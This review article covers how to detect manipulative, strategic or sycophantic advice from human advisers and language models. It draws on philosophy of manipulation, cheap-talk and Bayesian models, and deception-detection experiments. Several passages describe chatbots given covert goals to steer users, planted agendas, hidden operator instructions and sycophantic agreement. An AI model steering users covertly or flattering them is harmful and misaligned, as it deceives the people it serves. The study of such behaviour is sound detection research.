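# Detecting manipulative or strategic advice from language models and human advisers

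## What strategic, manipulative and flattering advice are, and what it takes to detect them

Manipulative advice is advice that an adviser chooses for its effect on the listener, either to pursue an aim the listener cannot see or in a way that bypasses the listener's reasoning. The adviser can be a person or a language model, the kind of AI system that generates a chatbot's replies. Philosophers have long argued about what counts as manipulative, economists have looked for such advice in the accounts of financial advisers, and AI researchers began studying it once people started asking chatbots about money, health and relationships. Detecting it means distinguishing it from other advice that may be just as bad for the listener and may use the same words.

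Suppose a saver asks an adviser whether to put her money in fund A or fund B. The two funds hold much the same shares, but A charges a far higher fee, so it is the worse buy. The adviser tells her to buy fund A.

Perhaps the adviser misread the fee table. That would be an honest error, which is wrong advice from an adviser that was trying to be right. Or the adviser may believe that expensive managers earn their fees, and tell everyone so. That is sincere bias, a consistent lean that the adviser doesn't choose for its effect on anyone. Or perhaps the saver first said how much she liked the look of fund A, and the adviser went along with her. Advice that bends towards what the listener already believes or wants to hear is sycophantic. The adviser may also earn a commission on A and have kept quiet about it. It would then have a hidden aim, which is an objective the adviser pursues and the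 listener doesn't know about.

Advice is strategic when the adviser chooses it for its effect on the listener, to serve the adviser's own aim. It can be true or false. An adviser who tells the saver about the commission and still argues for A may be giving strategic advice, but the saver can then discount it. Formal models address how much she should do so. Strategic advice becomes manipulative when it works by hiding the adviser's aim or bypassing the listener's reasoning.

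Much bad financial advice seems to come from advisers' mistaken beliefs rather than their commissions. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examines a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients, and finds that the advisers typically invest their own money the way they tell clients to. They trade often, chase returns, prefer expensive actively managed funds and earn net returns of −3% a year, about the same as their clients. They continue to invest this way after leaving the industry, so it is very unlikely that they do it just to persuade clients. An earlier version of the paper, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), also reports trades that served only the adviser. Someone who knew only that an adviser earned commissions would therefore often misjudge whether bad advice was self-serving or sincere.

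Sycophancy is the hardest of the four to define. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the older sense of the word is calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a person with motives. Research on models mostly drops the motive. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. But a model that doesn't know which fund is cheaper may also agree with the user, so agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. In the fund case, the model would count as sycophantic if it correctly named B when the saver gave no hint, but named A once she said she liked A.

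Sycophantic advice needn't be false, either. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards that cue, and epistemic integrity (roughly, independent judgement and due correction) suffers as a result. For example, if a saver picks the right fund for a silly reason and the adviser praises the reason, the advice is sycophantic.

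The four explanations differ in what would change the advice, which a single recommendation doesn't show. An adviser who made an honest error would switch to B after rereading the fee table. A sycophantic adviser would switch if the saver said she preferred B, and a commissioned one would switch if B started paying the commission. A sincerely biased adviser would still recommend A in all three cases.

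### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, with a major revision in 2026) groups the proposed definitions into families. One family defines manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This definition covers almost nothing if taken literally, since a saver who hears a slanted pitch for fund A still deliberates, but with bad information. Extending it to any non-rational influence makes it far too broad, because it then includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

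Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence. It affects people's decisions without their conscious awareness, or in a way that defeats assumptions they can usually rely on, such as that a financial adviser is trying to help. The standard objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though everyone notices them. Susser and colleagues reply that influence people notice is not manipulation. If someone notices a guilt trip and cannot resist it, they have been coerced; if they can resist but give in, they have been persuaded by a bad reason. The objection has less force for advice than for influence in general because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, talking up one option probably works best when the target thinks the adviser is objective.

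In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone away from certain ideals and into a faulty state of mind. The ideals are that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. The ideals that count are the ones the influencer holds for the target, so manipulation, like lying, depends on what the influencer believes. A man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie, and on the same reasoning an adviser who sincerely thinks A is the better fund does not manipulate by recommending it, however much the client loses. Other philosophers want the test to be whether the induced state really is faulty. Both versions have difficulty with pressure, because a person who gives in to nagging may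 have no false belief at all. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) tries to cover such cases by treating a choice against one's own better judgement as another induced mistake.

The secrecy account and the leading-astray account can lead to opposite verdicts on the same case. Susser and colleagues imagine a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one version, friends parade martinis in front of him. In another, friends who know he plans a night of drinking that he himself thinks unwise post true articles about alcohol and weight gain where he is likely to see them. Susser and colleagues count the articles as manipulation, because the friends' influence is hidden, but not the parade. Noggle's account seems to reverse both verdicts, because temptation is one of his standard cases of manipulation, while pointing someone to true and relevant facts is counsel. The definition of manipulative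 advice given earlier is more a compromise than a solution, since it counts advice as manipulative if it either has a hidden aim or bypasses reasoning.

Rational persuasion and lying are easier to define than manipulation. A rational persuader openly offers reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. A liar asserts something he does not believe so that someone else will believe it. Manipulation doesn't require lying. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. Noggle's example is a charity appeal that never mentions how much of the money goes on salaries.

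An adviser could pitch fund A misleadingly without saying anything false. The adviser might say that it beat fund B in three of the last five years, that its manager has twenty years' experience, and that several other clients moved into it this spring. Every statement may be true, and a fact-checker would pass the pitch, but it omits the fee and the commission, and much of its appeal comes from the choice of years. Close reading may not reveal manipulation either, because a sincerely biased adviser might give the same pitch word for word, believing those facts to be the important ones.

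### What "intent" can mean for a language model

Intent is hard to establish even in people. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it, and that she may not be aware of this aim. For a language model, "intent" can mean at least three things, some of which can be checked much more fully than others.

Intent can refer to an instruction. The company that deploys a model, known as the operator, can give it standing instructions that users don't see, such as to recommend fund A whenever possible. The intent is then the operator's. Checking for it is simple in principle, because it only requires reading the instruction. The operator and an auditor with access can do that, but the saver usually can't.

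It can also refer to a tendency left by training. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Models learn to imitate human text, some of which is manipulative. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, and if raters approve of an authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong, training will favour that tone. No document records such a tendency, but an observer can measure it by asking the same question many times under different conditions and seeing what changes the answer. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) would call the resulting behaviour manipulative even without intent, provided the manipulation serves the system's objective. This condition is meant to exclude behaviour that occurs by error.

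The most demanding sense requires a goal represented inside the model, meaning an internal state that stands for "the saver buys A" and shapes the choice of words. The working definition in Carroll and colleagues comes close to this. They propose that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is meant to separate a systematic pattern from a manipulative sentence that turns up by chance. One stricter version they discuss, modelled on criminal law, asks whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its workings and nobody can simply look it up. A model might also use concepts so different from people's that its planning would not look like planning to influence anyone.

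Outside observers can find partial evidence of a model's goals in its behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a model keeps changing its approach in whatever way preserves its influence over a resisting user, its behaviour looks planned. However, a well-trained habit of persistence could presumably look much the same.

### Tactic, aim and effect

A detector is any person, program or procedure that flags advice as manipulative. It might look for a tactic in the text, an aim behind it, or an effect on the listener. With fund A, the tactic is the selective list of facts, the aim is the commission, and the effect is that the saver moves her money. It is easy to measure one of these and then discuss the result as if it measured another.

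An adviser's tactics don't reliably reveal its aims. In Noggle's example, someone who vividly describes starving children may be playing on a listener's emotions or sincerely trying to make the listener give suffering its due weight. Covertness isn't conclusive either, because most users have little idea how a chatbot arrives at its answers, so in a weak sense nearly everything it does is covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

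Tactics also do not predict effects very well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Most participants discussed policy, finance or health with a chatbot that had a covert goal. How often the chatbot used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, then rated the conversations using four existing automated methods for rating manipulation and persuasion. The ratings did not track belief shift, the change in a listener's stated belief from before the advice to after it.

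A change in someone's beliefs is weak evidence of manipulation, because good advice changes beliefs too. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. Some of the hidden aims that Shen and colleagues gave their chatbots were even meant to benefit the user.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of manipulation should include its effects. Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as a "success concept", meaning that a person has been manipulated only if the influence worked, so an investigator must examine both the influencer's intentions and the target's decisions. Noggle treats the attempt as basic. For detecting bad advice, it seems better to look for the attempt, if only because a warning issued after the saver has bought the fund would come too late to help her much.

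### Hits, false alarms and honest advisers

Suppose a hundred savers each talk to an adviser on secret commission, and seventy say afterwards that the adviser was steering them. Their hit rate, the share of manipulative cases that a detector flags, is 70 per cent. Now suppose another hundred savers talk to advisers with no stake in the outcome, and seventy of them say the same thing. The false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases that a detector wrongly flags, is also 70 per cent. Equal rates mean that the savers distrust advisers in general and are not detecting manipulation.

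A study in which every adviser is manipulative can measure belief shift and count how many people became suspicious, but it cannot show whether participants can tell a manipulative adviser from an honest one. A participant who distrusted everybody would get a perfect score. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues have this limit. Both groups that talked to the chatbot met one with a covert goal, and the comparison group read information cards that also favoured one option. This design is reasonable for studying influence, which was the purpose of the experiments.

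The remaining quantity is the base rate, the share of all advice that is manipulative. Experimenters choose it when they design a study. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) built a test set in which half the chatbot responses carried a planted agenda. Researchers can measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate on a balanced set, but the manipulative share may be far below half in ordinary use. When manipulation is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

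The choice of honest advisers also affects what a test measures. If they all give correct and balanced advice, a detector can do well by flagging wrong or one-sided recommendations, without learning anything about the advisers' aims. It would then also flag the adviser who misread the fee table and the one whose own pension is in fund A. A harder test would put those two in the honest group and have them recommend fund A in much the same words as the adviser on commission.

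## Theory: how a listener should weigh advice from someone with a stake

A saver who finds out that her adviser earns a commission still has reason to give the advice some weight, because the adviser knows things she doesn't and on many questions they want nearly the same outcome. How much she should believe depends on how far their interests differ and how much she knows about the difference. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1980s, and cognitive scientists have taken it up more recently.

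### When the listener knows the bias

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the model that most later work starts from. An adviser observes a state of the world that the listener can't see, and sends a message. The listener then takes an action, and the action and the state determine how well each of them does. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the choice of message affects the adviser only through the listener's action.

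Suppose the state is the share of savings, from 0 to 1, that the saver ought to hold in stocks. Before she hears any advice, she thinks every value equally likely. She wants her actual share to match the state. The adviser earns a little more on stocks, so it wants her share to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between her actual share and the share they wanted. The saver knows b but not the state.

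If b is 0.1, the adviser cannot credibly report the exact state. If the saver believed exact figures, an adviser who saw 0.40 would say 0.50. The saver cannot fix this by subtracting 0.1 from every report, because the adviser would then add 0.2.

A vaguer message can survive, as a lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare shows for this version of the model. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", with a cut at some value c. After "low" the saver picks the middle of the lower range, c/2, and after "high" the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. An adviser who sees a state of exactly c must be indifferent between the two words, or it would shade the truth near the cut. Its ideal share, c + b, must therefore lie midway between her two possible actions. Solving for c gives

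c = 1/2 − 2b,

which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. The saver holds 0.15 in stocks after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At the cut the adviser would like 0.40, and both actions miss that by 0.25.

"Low" narrows the state to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide, so advice that goes against the adviser's lean is more precise. It has to be, because the adviser would always say "high" if that word were less vague.

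Adding a third word doesn't work at this level of bias. Each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, so with b = 0.1 the second and third ranges would be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long, which together is more than the whole scale. In general, k messages require b to be below 1/(2k(k − 1)), so three messages require a bias under 1/12, or about 0.083.

As b rises towards 0.25, the cut falls to 0 and the "low" range disappears. Once b reaches 0.25, no message carries any information, and the saver does best to hold 0.5 whatever the adviser says, even though the two still agree that she should hold more stocks when the state is higher. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, that talk is also uninformative in the more extreme case where the adviser wants the same action regardless of the facts. The commissioned adviser who wants every client in fund A is in that position,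 unless something such as conscience or reputation restrains it.

The adviser's lack of credibility also hurts the adviser. With b = 0.1, two-word advice lowers the saver's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, and the adviser's average loss falls by the same amount, from 0.093 to 0.041. If the adviser could commit to reporting the exact state, its loss would be only 0.01. Even the modest gain from two-word advice is not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium, known as babbling, in which the saver ignores everything the adviser says, so the adviser has no reason to say anything meaningful.

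This advice is strategic but not manipulative in the sense defined earlier. The saver knows the adviser's bias and interprets each word correctly, so she has nothing to detect. Detection becomes a problem when she is unsure what the adviser wants.

### Working back from words to motives

Psychologists call the habit of adjusting one's belief to the source epistemic vigilance. In a 2010 review, Dan Sperber and colleagues said that a listener should consider the speaker's competence on the topic and motive for speaking. Competence affects the risk of honest error, and motive affects most of the other ways advice goes wrong. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) reports that research since that review has dealt mainly with competence, and presents a model of vigilance about motives.

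The model begins with what the adviser values:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × adviser's reward.

The number λ (lambda) represents the adviser's benevolence. At λ = 1 the adviser cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 it cares only about itself.

The adviser then chooses what to say by imagining a naive listener, who takes statements at face value, and working out what that listener would do after each possible statement. It is more likely to choose statements with a higher expected joint reward. The probability of a statement is proportional to exp(β × expected joint reward), where β measures how reliably the adviser picks its best option.

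The real listener reasons backwards through this process. For each possible set of facts, she works out how likely an adviser with these motives would be to say what it said. She multiplies that by the probability she gave those facts beforehand, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If she is unsure about the adviser's reward or its benevolence, she averages over the possibilities.

A simplified example with two funds shows the arithmetic. One fund is worth 1 to the saver and the other 0, and she initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better one. A naive saver would buy whichever fund the adviser named. The example uses β = 10, as Oktar and colleagues do in their simulations. The adviser cares equally about itself and the saver (λ = 0.5) and earns a commission on A that is worth 1 to it.

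If A is the better fund, recommending A gives a joint reward of 1 and recommending B gives 0, so the adviser almost always recommends A. If B is better, each recommendation gives 0.5, so the adviser recommends each fund half the time. The adviser is therefore about twice as likely to recommend A when A is better than when B is, and a recommendation of A should raise the saver's confidence that A is better from 0.50 to 0.67. Without the commission, the same recommendation would have raised it to 0.99. Other values of λ give the following results.

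| Adviser's benevolence (λ) | Confidence in A after "A", no commission | Confidence in A after "A", commission on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Statisticians call this effect "explaining away". The commission accounts for the recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the fund is good, though not evidence that the fund is bad. In the top row, the recommendation leaves the saver's estimate unchanged. But if the commissioned adviser with λ = 0.5 says "B", she can be more than 99 per cent sure that B is better.

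A larger stake can make advice more credible when the adviser's and listener's rewards rise and fall together. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* extends the model to such cases, for example a credit card's referral bonus that the recommender splits with the new customer. A bigger bonus makes the card better for both, so the listener should believe the recommendation more. A simple rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from their perceived goodwill works acceptably when the rewards are independent, but it wrongly lowers trust as a shared bonus grows. In the paper's experiments, people's judgements moved in the direction the model predicts in both situations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later used the same equations as a standard for language models in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*

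These calculations mostly assume that the saver knows about the commission. If she instead thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a commission, and λ is still 0.5, hearing "A" leaves her about 80 per cent sure that A is better. That is too trusting if there is a commission and too wary if there isn't. Hearing "A" also raises her probability of a commission from 0.5 to only 0.6, so she needs more than one recommendation to learn much about the adviser.

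### Diagnosing an adviser from its record

Suppose the saver thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her adviser is strategic. A strategic adviser always recommends fund A, while an honest one recommends the better fund 80 per cent of the time. After each recommendation, she eventually finds out which fund was better.

The adviser says A, and B turns out to have been better. A strategic adviser would certainly have said A, while an honest one would have made this mistake with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the adviser is strategic:

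(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68.

A second wrong "A" multiplies the likelihood for an honest adviser by 0.2 again, and suspicion rises to 0.30 / 0.328, or about 0.91. If the first mistake had been a wrong "B", suspicion would have fallen to zero, because a strategic adviser never says B. A detector that only counted errors would miss this difference, since both mistakes cost the saver money.

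The result depends on two assumptions. The second wrong "A" raises suspicion so much only if an honest adviser's mistakes are independent. An adviser who misread the fee table once and kept using the same notes would repeat the mistake, and the saver would learn almost nothing new from the repetition. A wrong "B" clears the adviser only if strategic advisers never say B. If they say it one time in ten to look respectable, a wrong "B" lowers suspicion only from 0.30 to 0.18.

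A track record cannot distinguish a strategic adviser from a sincerely biased one if both always make the same recommendation. Suppose the saver's adviser is strategic with probability 0.3, sincerely biased towards A with probability 0.2, and honest and unbiased with probability 0.5. The sincerely biased adviser believes in A and always recommends it. After two wrong "A"s, the probabilities are 0.58, 0.38 and 0.04. The saver has nearly ruled out the unbiased adviser, but the strategic adviser is still one and a half times as likely as the sincerely biased one. Twenty more wrong "A"s would leave that ratio unchanged, because both advisers would recommend A every time.

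A listener can tell the two advisers apart only when something changes that matters to one and not the other, such as the commission moving from A to B. A change of audience can also reveal the difference, because an adviser choosing for itself has nobody to steer, as with the Canadian advisers investing their own money. A sycophantic adviser whose clients all like A will also recommend A every time, until it meets a client who prefers B.

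Such comparisons can fail because a strategic adviser may keep recommending A for a while after the commission moves, to avoid detection. A saver with a human adviser may also have to wait years for a suitable change in commission, whereas an experimenter can reverse the commission and put the same question to a fresh copy of a language model.

### Noise, patience and reputation

In the Bayesian example, how much a wrong "A" should raise suspicion depends heavily on how often honest advisers make mistakes. If they never did, a single wrong "A" would prove that the adviser was strategic. If they were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would raise the probability that the adviser was strategic from 0.30 to just 0.52. An adviser who steers clients is therefore safest in fields where honest experts are often wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate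 Markets*, study people who have inside information about an asset and make public announcements about it. Because the information is noisy, the public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie or a mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

A strategic adviser can also give accurate advice to build trust. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives and can judge them only by the adviser's actions. Consistently accurate and valuable information makes an adviser credible, so even a hostile adviser has a reason to be accurate for a time. In some situations, it then benefits from using that credibility to mislead the listener.

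Good early advice should reassure the saver only partly. Suppose, as before, that 30 per cent of advisers are strategic, but that half of these steer clients to A at once while the other half begin by behaving exactly like honest advisers. The saver hears "B", and B proves to be better. She can rule out the impatient half, so the probability that her adviser is strategic falls from 0.30 to 0.18. The remaining risk comes entirely from patient advisers, whom her test cannot distinguish from honest ones. If they are waiting until she invests her pension, a good record on small sums is poor evidence about their advice on that decision.

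Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, model how an adviser might manage its reputation over a long series of announcements. The adviser always wants the listener to take the same action, as a health agency might always want people to take precautions. The public can't tell whether the adviser is acting strategically or following a fixed and mostly truthful habit. In the equilibrium that is best for the adviser, once its reputation is very high, it lies whenever a lie serves it and the public still follows the recommendation. At lower levels it mixes truth with lies, and in their computations it is generally less truthful the better its reputation. According to an earlier result that the paper cites, such an adviser eventually loses its reputation, but this can take a very long time and doesn't compensate the listeners it misled before then.

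### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Sobel, and Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a good adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asks whether a good adviser would do so. In his model, a good adviser wants exactly what the listener wants, while a bad one always pushes the listener in the same known direction. The adviser has imperfect information, and the listener learns the truth after acting. The two then play a second round, in which the listener gives more weight to an adviser who seems good.

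The fund example with two kinds of adviser is a special case of this model, in which the bad adviser always says A. The saver starts 70 per cent confident that the adviser is good. After an "A" that proves wrong, her confidence drops to 32 per cent. After an "A" that proves right, it also drops, to 65 per cent, because bad advisers say A more often than good ones even when A is better. Any "B" raises her confidence, whether it proves right or wrong. Morris proves that the direction of each change is the same in every equilibrium in which the advice carries information.

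An honest adviser who concludes that A is better therefore has a reason to say B. It may want to protect its reputation only so that the saver will listen next time, when it expects to have something useful to tell her. Morris's own example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her later advice on other matters, so she may recommend affirmative action instead.

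If the later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the advice conveys no information. As honest advisers say B more often to protect themselves, listeners become more suspicious of A and less likely to believe it. Bad advisers then gain little by saying A, so they start saying B too, to look honest. Morris can guarantee a total loss of information only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the damage.

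Suspicion also leads bad advisers to slant their advice less, and it can help the listener tell good advisers from bad ones before a more important decision. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm depends on the case. The distortion need not arise if the adviser has perfect information and cares enough about the future, or if it can prove afterwards what it knew. It is also less likely if the good adviser values telling the truth for its own sake.

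A detector can therefore change the advice it evaluates. One that flags every recommendation of A will catch advisers who earn a commission on A, but it will also penalise honest advisers when A is the right answer, giving them a reason to stop recommending it.

### Cues that theory predicts to be informative

A confident or caring tone is not evidence of honesty, because a dishonest adviser can adopt one just as easily as an honest one. Claims that the listener can check are harder to fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so an adviser can withhold it but cannot lie. In those models, the listener can also learn from what the adviser leaves out. An adviser with a low fee would disclose it, so the saver should suspect that an undisclosed fee is high.

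The models suggest looking for these cues:

- Advice that goes against the adviser's known interest. This is strong evidence that the adviser means it, but weaker if the adviser knows it is under suspicion and wants to clear its name.
- Errors that all favour the same option. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides, unless they share a cause. A one-sided record points to some kind of lean, which may be sincere.
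- A recommendation that switches when the commission moves to another option, while the facts stay the same. This is the best evidence of strategic advice.
- A recommendation that follows the listener's stated preference, which points to sycophancy.
- A large stake that the listener does not share. It lowers the value of a favourable recommendation without showing that the recommendation is wrong.
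- Advice that is reliable on small matters and slanted on large ones. A listener who has seen only the small matters cannot yet use this cue.
- Silence about a checkable fact that the adviser must know and that would count against its recommendation, although sincere bias can produce the same silence.

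## Experiments with human advisers

Psychologists have studied lying for much longer than slanted advice. In the usual experiment, some people lie and others tell the truth, normally in equal numbers, and judges say which is which. Researchers can then measure both the hit rate (how often judges identify lies as lies) and the false-alarm rate (how often they mistake honest statements for lies), and compare the two to see whether the judges can tell lies from honest statements.

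### Telling lies from truths

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment and saw strangers only briefly. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They spotted 47 per cent of the lies but mistook 39 per cent of the truths for lies.

Lies are hard to detect partly because liars behave much like everyone else. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a meta-analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which liars and truth tellers overlapped by 96 per cent on the typical cue. People also look for the wrong signs. Most expect liars to avert their eyes, which liars don't do. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), people also strongly associate deception with seeming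 incompetent. This leads people taking advice to suspect an honest adviser who fumbles with the fee table, but not a fluent one who earns commission.

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what they hear, without even considering that it might be a lie, unless something makes them suspicious. Levine thinks this default is mostly good, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people open to the occasional liar. Suspicious people catch more lies but also doubt more truths, so suspicion alone leaves their overall accuracy about the same.

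Levine also warns that accuracy measured in a test with equal numbers of lies and truths does not carry over to other base rates. If only one statement in twenty were a lie, and people still judged lies and truths correctly at the average rates Bond and DePaulo found, their accuracy would rise to 60 per cent, because people mostly believe what they hear and most of it would now be true. But only about 6 per cent of the statements they flagged as lies would be lies.

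Detail is a better cue to lying than the others, as people describing something they really did tend to give more of it than people making it up. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in nine studies. In the first three, the liars had just staged the theft of an exam and claimed to have been on campus as ordinary students. Judges who could use any cue did no better than chance, even when offered money for accuracy. Other judges rated only how detailed each statement was, and a cut-off on those ratings sorted 65 to 67 per cent of the statements correctly. In a small live test with 44 interviewees, four interviewers classified an account as honest if it scored at least six out of ten for detail. They were right about 91 per cent of the honest accounts and 67 per cent of the false ones.

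Adding cues seemed to make judges less accurate. In the last study, judges who relied on detail alone were right 66 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for those who weighed detail along with three other cues. A smaller, earlier study found a similar gap. Zickfeld and Elbæk confirmed the later result but not the earlier one in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*.

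The detail rule probably won't help the saver with her two funds. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that they showed it works only for accounts of remembered events, where honest people can and will supply specifics. A liar has to invent such an account, but an adviser selling fund A can take true details from its brochure and, if paid a commission, has good reason to memorize them.

The saver also needs to know more than whether the adviser is lying. Slanted advice may contain nothing false, and an adviser who is mistaken or sincerely biased is not lying, however bad the advice. But the saver may know what the adviser stands to gain, which would give her an advantage over the judges.

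### Discounting a known motive

Oktar and colleagues first tested their model of vigilance on 77 American adults. The participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card, and rated the card when the recommender would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. They rated it higher when the recommender was closer to them, and lower as the bonus grew. With strangers, ratings fell below the neutral midpoint, although in the researchers' simulations a selfish motive could at most cancel a recommendation, not turn it into evidence against the card. The participants apparently thought that a stranger with a bonus might be promoting a bad card.

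A larger experiment in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* added recommendations about houses and prescriptions, with 626 participants. For each type of advice, the model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings across sixteen combinations of adviser and payment at between 0.94 and 0.99. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, and the mean correlation for single participants was lower, at 0.60. The cruder rule of subtracting incentive from goodwill fitted the ratings slightly better overall than the rational model. The rational model better predicted the subtler pattern that a bonus matters less when the adviser cares more about the listener.

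In a second experiment, 555 people judged cases where adviser and listener shared the payment. The rational model's predictions still correlated with average ratings at 0.96 for each type of advice, while the crude rule's predictions tended to run in the wrong direction. The researchers had explained the shared payment to everyone and then excluded 83 people who still didn't understand it. So people can reason well about shared incentives once they understand them, but the experiment didn't measure how often they would notice such incentives unprompted.

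These results don't show whether people can detect dishonest advice, because the advisers were imaginary and there was no honest or dishonest advice to tell apart. The participants also read the exact size of each bonus and rated all four sizes, which must have made the payment hard to ignore.

Watson and Morgan (2025), in *An Experimental Test of Epistemic Vigilance*, studied real pairs of players with either cooperative or competitive incentives. They compared advice that one player deliberately gave with an answer that the other player secretly observed, which the first player had no reason to slant. A player who ignores even the observed answer presumably doubts the other's competence, while one who ignores only the advice doubts the other's motive. Competition made players more dishonest and reduced their influence on each other. Players therefore had good reason to be wary, but they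 could have been reacting to the incentives rather than to anything odd in a particular piece of advice.

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Knowing an adviser's motive doesn't tell a listener how much to discount the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the listener's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Only some of the listeners whose advisers earned more from high estimates learned of this incentive.

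Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed interest in high estimates suggested about $20, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested about $24. Disclosure seems to have made advisers exaggerate more, perhaps because they expected listeners to discount the advice, or because they felt that exaggerating was fair once listeners had been warned. The listeners' own estimates averaged about $14, $17 and $18, respectively. Listeners who knew about the adviser's interest subtracted more from the advice, but the extra amount (less than $3) didn't offset the extra exaggeration (about $4).

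This result is consistent with the credit card experiments, since people in both discounted advice in the right direction. With the coins, they also had to judge how much to discount, and they had no easy way to learn how far a typical adviser would exaggerate. By contrast, the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the adviser's bias exactly.

Later studies of disclosure had mixed results. The same three researchers found similar effects with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but Ismayilov and Potters concluded otherwise in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. Whether people follow advice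 can therefore be a poor measure of how much they suspect the adviser.

### Learning from an adviser's record

Listeners can learn a good deal about an adviser when they soon find out whether each piece of advice was right. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu et al., 2014), 16 pairs of volunteers played a lottery game. One player used a pie chart of the odds to predict which of two outcomes would occur. The other had better information and gave a recommendation. The adviser's incentives changed during the game, so the adviser sometimes benefited from helping the other player and sometimes from misleading them.

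The researchers compared several mathematical models of how the players learned. In the best-fitting model, players tracked how reliable the advice was and how quickly the adviser's intentions seemed to be changing. They relied more on their estimate of the adviser when they thought those intentions were stable. The fitted model also predicted the advisers' own reports of the strategy they had used, which suggests that the players' estimates reflected the advisers' actual strategies.

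This comes closer to detection than the credit card experiments do, because the advisers did have changing reasons to mislead. But players could have done it by tracking accuracy alone. An adviser whose information got worse for a while would give a similar run of bad advice, and a player who responded only to the run would treat that adviser the same as one who was misleading them.

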